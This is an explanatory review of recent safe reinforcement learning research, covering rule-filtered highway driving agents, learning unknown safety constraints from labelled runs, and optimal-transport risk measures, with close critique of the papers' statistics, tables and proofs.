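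A better rule could correct this without any learning. Nageshrao and colleagues describe their checks only as similar to those of RSS, and Baheri's experiments compare the predictor with the simple gap rule alone, so we don't know how the full RSS rules would have performed. The charge of rigidity has some support elsewhere, since Krasowski and colleagues found that their agent drove more cautiously than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic.

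### Later highway systems

Other groups have continued to combine rules with learning, often giving the rules more control. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2023), Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah divide the area around the vehicle into eight zones and let the agent move into a lane only if the zones on that side are free. Other rules set its speed. A journal version appeared in January 2026 as *Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*.

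The agent had no collisions in 1,500 training episodes among recorded highway traffic. The team then switched off the lane filter and ran 50 test episodes in each direction. The agent trained with the filter collided 2 times in one direction and 3 in the other, compared with 14 and 5 for an ordinary agent. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 2 and 14, but it could easily explain the one between 3 and 5.

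Yan and colleagues' system calculates safe distances to four neighbouring cars and looks up which actions are allowed. If the main network picks a forbidden action, another network trained without that action chooses instead. The full system has 11 networks. In ordinary two-lane traffic, it had no collisions in training or testing.

In the harder test, neighbouring cars forced their way into the agent's lane. The agent avoided collisions in 92.9% of episodes, compared with 38.0% under an earlier method that tries actions in the order one network ranks them until it finds an allowed one. Much of the difference comes from better rules, since the earlier method reached 87.5% when Yan and colleagues added their own mapping module, which includes improved checks for cars near a lane line.

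With more than two lanes, the new system had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. The result for normal traffic comes from 1,000 episodes of at most 40 seconds, so by the earlier calculation it does not rule out a collision about every 3.7 hours. The car's speed was also capped at 10 m/s (36 km/h), very slow for a highway. When every distance check fails, the lookup table lists keeping the current speed as the safe action, without proof that it is safe.

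Baheri's driving papers have had little visible influence on this work. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, a 2021 paper on a related problem, lists the 2019 highway paper among its references. Sharifi and colleagues cite Baheri's 2020 work to explain that their network chooses only lanes, while his also chooses speeds. Yan and colleagues compare their system with human drivers and six other algorithms, none of them Baheri's.

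## What did Baheri's later work do about unknown safety rules and unpredictable outcomes?

The highway systems relied on numbers that engineers chose in advance, such as the 3-second time to collision and the 15 m minimum gap. Baheri and two of his students, Lunet Yifru and Zahra Shahrooei, have since worked on cases where nobody knows the right numbers, or where the danger comes from not knowing what an action will do. They tested their methods on simulated robots and grid worlds, not on cars.

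### Learning a limit from labelled runs

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert knows the form of a safety rule but not the numbers in it. They write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For a robot that has to stay between two boundaries, the rule is

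$$G\,\neg\big((x < x_L) \lor (x > x_R)\big)$$

In words, the robot's position x is never (G¬, "always not") left of x_L or (∨) right of x_R. The method has to find x_L and x_R.

STL also assigns each run a robustness value, the margin by which the run keeps or breaks the rule. If the rule is that x always stays below 1, the robustness is the smallest value of 1 − x during the run. A run that peaks at 0.9 has a robustness of 0.1, and one that peaks at 1.2 has −0.2.

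The method starts with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones, then repeats four steps:

1. It fits the unknown numbers to all the labelled runs.
2. It trains a policy under the resulting rule.
3. It runs the trained policy 50 times, and the expert labels each run safe or unsafe.
4. If enough of the runs are safe, it stops. Otherwise it adds them to the labelled data and returns to step 1.

A good rule should give every safe run a positive robustness and every unsafe run a negative one. Step 1 therefore looks for the numbers that minimise

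$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{safe runs the rule rejects}}{\text{all safe runs}} + \frac{\text{unsafe runs the rule accepts}}{\text{all unsafe runs}}\right)$$

Averaging the two rates matters when one kind of run is rare. With 95 safe runs and 5 unsafe ones, a rule that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time, but f would be 0.5, no better than guessing. The formula also gives both mistakes equal weight, although accepting a dangerous run is usually worse than rejecting a harmless one.

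The value of f jumps whenever a run changes sides, so there is no smooth slope to follow. Yifru and Baheri use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values of f computed so far and then tries the numbers with the highest expected improvement. Baheri had used the same technique as a doctoral student to design airborne wind energy systems.

In step 2, each time step costs 1 if it breaks the learned rule and 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises reward subject to a limit d on the total cost per episode, J_C. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into a single objective:

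$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

Here J_R is the expected reward. The multiplier λ determines how heavily violations are penalized, and the program adjusts it during training by adding a multiple of J_C − d. Yifru and Baheri set d to 0, and a cost cannot be negative, so in their experiments λ can only rise or stay the same. The underlying algorithm is TD3, which handles continuous actions such as motor forces and, like DDQN, uses a second network to reduce overestimates.

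### How well did the learned rules work?

Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. In Circle, a robot earns reward for circling quickly near the edge of a disc but must not cross either of two boundaries. In Goal, the robot must reach a series of targets without entering any of eight circular hazards, whose 16 coordinates the method has to learn. In Half Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot must stay below an unknown speed limit.

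They compared their agent with one that had no safety rule and another that knew the true rule. The table gives the average reward per episode, then the average number of violations, at the end of training over three random seeds.

| Task | No rule | True rule known | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.41 | 57.0 / 8.39 |
| Goal | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
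| Half Cheetah | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.67 | 2,115 / 0.62 |

Learning a rule was far better than having none in Circle and Half Cheetah. In Goal, it only halved the violations, to five times as many as the agent that knew the rule committed. Yifru and Baheri write that their method reached zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks, but none of these averages is zero.

The learned numbers help to explain the results. In Circle, the true boundaries are at −1.20 and 1.0, while the learned ones are at −0.93 and 1.064, so the robot gives up safe space on the left and may stray past the true boundary on the right. In Goal, one learned hazard is 0.4 from its true position, a distance equal to the hazard's radius. The learned circle covers only about 39% of the real one, so the agent can cross most of that hazard without a penalty. This may be why it earned more reward than the agent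 that knew the rule.

In Half Cheetah, the learned speed limit is 3.35 and the true one is 3.21, yet the learned rule classified every labelled run correctly. Any limit between the highest speed reached in a safe run and the lowest top speed of an unsafe run would have classified them all correctly, and f does not favour the lower end of that range. It is also unclear whether the 0.62 violations breached the true limit or the learned one. Training used the learned limit, and a count based on it would miss every step at a speed between 3.21 and 3.35.

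The stopping rule is also lenient. The loop stops the first time that at least 90% of a round's 50 runs are safe in Circle and Half Cheetah, or 75% in Goal. A policy that is safe in only 85% of runs on average has about a 22% chance of passing the 90% test in any one round. The loop took an average of 9 rounds in Circle, 17 in Goal and 6 in Half Cheetah, or about 450, 850 and 300 labels.

To save time, a program rather than a person supplied those labels by checking each run against the true rule, which the learning algorithm could not see. The experiments therefore show what the method can do with error-free labels and a rule template that exactly fits the hazard. They do not test labelling mistakes, disagreement between experts, or a template that omits the real danger. Yifru and Baheri list the need for a template and for human labelling as limitations, and state that the method does not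 guarantee a safe policy.

The method also does not make exploration safe, because the agent keeps breaking the true rule while the method is still learning it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports no violations during training on Safety Gymnasium tasks, but its filter requires an advance definition of what counts as unsafe.

### Steering with a map of safe places

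Baheri's other line of work uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little work as possible. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

Suppose an agent spends 70% of its time in square A, beside an obstacle, and 30% in the neighbouring square B, and an expert would prefer 40% and 60%. The most efficient way to match the expert's preference is to move 0.3 of the probability from A to B. If the amount moved is multiplied by the squared distance, the total is 0.3 × 1² = 0.3. If B were two squares away, it would be 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is based on the smallest total that can turn one into the other.

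Baheri (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory*, proposed subtracting a multiple of this cost from the agent's return, so that it would favour policies whose visits match the expert's map. He proved that the policy with the lowest cost is "safer", but he defined "safer" as closer to the map, so the theorem is true almost by definition. It doesn't show whether the map is right, and the paper has no experiments.

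A year later came a working algorithm. Shahrooei and Baheri (2024), in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, add a bonus to the ordinary Q-learning target for a move from s to s′:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta\, T(s,s')\,\lVert s-s' \rVert^2$$

T(s, s′) is the amount of probability that the optimal transport plan moves from s to s′, and β sets the size of the bonus. In the example with neighbouring squares, moving from A to B earns a bonus of 0.3β and moving back earns no bonus. The program cancels each bonus once the agent has received it, then computes a new plan at the end of the episode. Because the agent moves one square at a time, it can only collect bonuses for transport between neighbouring squares, so any probability that the plan moves further has no effect on learning.

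The test used a 15 by 15 grid with obstacles. The map gave each square a safety value of 1, minus 0.3 for each neighbouring obstacle or border, and gave the goal a value of 1. Over 500 episodes and five random seeds, the agent hit obstacles 30% less often than standard Q-learning and settled on a stable policy about 150 episodes sooner.

Its reported return was also higher, but Shahrooei and Baheri explain that this was to be expected because the return includes the bonus, which is never negative. The collision count is better evidence, but the map reveals where the obstacles are, while the standard Q-learning agent had to find them by hitting them. A fairer comparison would have given that agent the same information, such as through a small penalty for squares next to an obstacle.

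A map of this kind is also poorly suited to an agent that has to reach a goal. It describes how an agent should divide its time among all the squares, so an agent that matched it perfectly would wander over the whole grid and spend 40% as much time in an empty corner as in an open square. Only the reward for reaching the goal discourages this. Shahrooei and Baheri say their main concerns are the need for an accurate map and the computing time that repeated transport calculations would take on larger problems.

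### Preferring predictable actions

Shahrooei and Baheri's next method, presented in *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs no map. They define safety as choosing actions with more predictable consequences, and estimate predictability from the agent's own experience.

They build on SARSA, a standard RL algorithm whose target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. (Q-learning uses the best available action instead.) For every action in a state, the agent keeps its Q-value and the most recent target. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, does the same with the targets, and finds the cheapest way to turn one set of shares into the other. The risk score of an action is

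$$U(s,a) = \frac{\text{net share the plan moves into or out of } a}{\text{total cost of the plan}}$$

Apart from its random exploration, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − βU(s, a).

In the experiments, moving a share between any two different actions has a cost of 1, which simplifies the calculation. The net share moved for each action is the gap between its two shares, and the total cost is half the sum of these gaps, ignoring a smoothing term that speeds up the computation. Shahrooei and Baheri illustrate the method with four actions and β = 0.5, where the gaps add up to 0.64 and the total cost is 0.32.

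| Action | Q-value and its share | Share of latest targets | Gap | Risk score U | Q − 0.5U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| a₂ | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.375 | 0.113 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.781 | −0.291 |
| a₄ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.088 |

Standard SARSA would choose a₄, which has the highest Q-value. The new method chooses a₂, a compromise between a₄ and the lowest-risk action, a₁.

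In the example, action a₃ gets the worst risk score even though its latest result was better than expected, because the score ignores the direction of the surprise. The method divides every gap by half their sum, so the four scores always add up to 2 and would be the same if all the gaps were a hundred times smaller. They therefore rank the actions within a state but don't measure how unpredictable the state is, and the penalty doesn't shrink as the estimates improve.

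Ignoring distance also removes much of the reason for using optimal transport. Zhu and colleagues describe the choice of cost function as the way to build in knowledge of which states or actions are close together. When every move has the same cost, subtraction gives the same net flows, so using it here could avoid most of the computing time that Shahrooei and Baheri list as a limitation.

### Results on three small tasks

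The clearest gains came in a cliff-walking task on a 7 by 10 grid. The agent earns 101 points for reaching the goal and loses 49 for falling off the cliff and 1 for each step. If it enters either of two trap squares, it is forced downwards until it falls. The table gives average failures over training and the average return in the last 20 episodes, with its standard deviation.

| | SARSA | Q-learning | New method |
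|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 72.74 | 61.46 | 21.74 |
| Return | 72.5 ± 36.1 | 74.6 ± 28.5 | 88.0 ± 10.7 |

By these counts, the new method had 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. Shahrooei and Baheri give 35% and 30% in their text, which don't match their table. The new method also had the fewest failures with six traps (30 versus 197 and 78) and on a grid about nine times as large (196 versus 524 and 363).

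It is less clear that predictability explains the improvement, because the traps, as described, do the same thing every time, so the surroundings are not random. The variation may come from the agent's own exploration. Next to the cliff, SARSA's target depends on whether the next action happens to be fatal, so actions that lead there will have unstable targets. The risk penalty is also small. Risk scores cannot exceed 1, so even with β at 1, the highest value in the team's sensitivity test, the penalty can never outweigh more than one point, the amount the agent loses by taking a single step. It probably mainly affects choices between actions with similar Q-values.

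The second task was a 10 by 10 grid with 33 "slippery" squares, each of which gives a random reward between −12 and 10. Ordinary squares always give −1. If all the random rewards are equally likely, their average is also −1, so slippery squares are unpredictable but no worse on average than ordinary ones. The new method visited slippery squares less often and had an average return of −12.0, against −13.4 for Q-learning and −15.7 for SARSA, though returns varied widely for all three. The test shows that the agent avoids variation, which counts as avoiding harm only under the paper's definition of safety.

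In the third task, a rover had to cross a grid without seeing the obstacles directly, and the gains almost disappeared. With three obstacles, failures fell by 5%, from 2,806 to 2,663. With ten, they fell by 1%, and the average return was worse than the standard algorithm's, at −264 against −248. Shahrooei and Baheri suggest that when different places look alike to the agent, its value estimates become unreliable, and so does a risk score based on them. A car faces the same problem when a lorry or a bend hides part of the road.

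### Does the theorem show that the agent is safer?

Shahrooei and Baheri also offer a proof that their method reduces visits to unsafe states. They call an action unsafe if it leads to such a state with at least a given probability. They argue that if β is large enough, the agent will spend at most c times as large a share of its time in unsafe states as it would without the risk score, where c is less than 1.

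The proof assumes, but does not establish, that every unsafe action has a risk score above some threshold and every other action has a score below it. The score measures disagreement between an action's Q-value and its latest target, so it can be low for an action that does the same harm every time. If a move always ends in a 49-point fall, its Q-value settles at −49, the same as each new target.

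With a small β this matters little, because the low Q-value keeps the agent away. But the theorem requires a large β, which lets the risk score outweigh the Q-value. Suppose a guaranteed fall has a Q-value of −49 and a risk score of 0, while two harmless but variable routes each have a Q-value of 0. If the latest targets shift some share from one route to the other, each route has a risk score of 1. With β at 100, the fall is valued at −49 and each route at −100, so the agent chooses the fall.

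The last step of the proof has a separate fault. The proof shows that the share of time an agent spends in unsafe states is *at most* the rate of entering them divided by the lowest probability of leaving, but for the ordinary agent it needs the share to be *at least* that much. If an agent enters unsafe states on 10% of all steps and leaves them with an average probability of 0.8, it spends 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of its time there. If its lowest probability of leaving is 0.5, the bound is 0.1/0.5 = 20%, and the proof would need 12.5% to be at least 20%. The step would work if both agents left unsafe states at the same average rate, but the proof only assumes that they behave similarly there. Support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

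### Other recent work

Baheri has also used optimal transport for purposes other than safety. Baheri (2025) and two co-authors used the Wasserstein distance to make training more stable in actor-critic methods, where one network chooses actions and another estimates their value.

Judging by their titles, two 2025 journal articles on Baheri's publication list appear to deal with formal guarantees. One concerns networks based on Lyapunov and barrier functions, mathematical tools for proving that a system stays stable and avoids unsafe states. The other is about bandits, a simpler kind of learning problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, and its title includes the phrase "safety guarantees".

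In September 2026, Baheri won a grant to develop tools for assuring the safety of symmetry-aware AI, according to RIT's *Baheri awarded grant for safety of symmetry-aware AI systems* (2026). These systems have symmetries built in, so that, for example, rotating the input rotates the output to match. The project, "Red-Teaming and Assurance for Geometric AI in Defense Autonomy", includes benchmarks for geometric AI in safety-critical autonomous systems.
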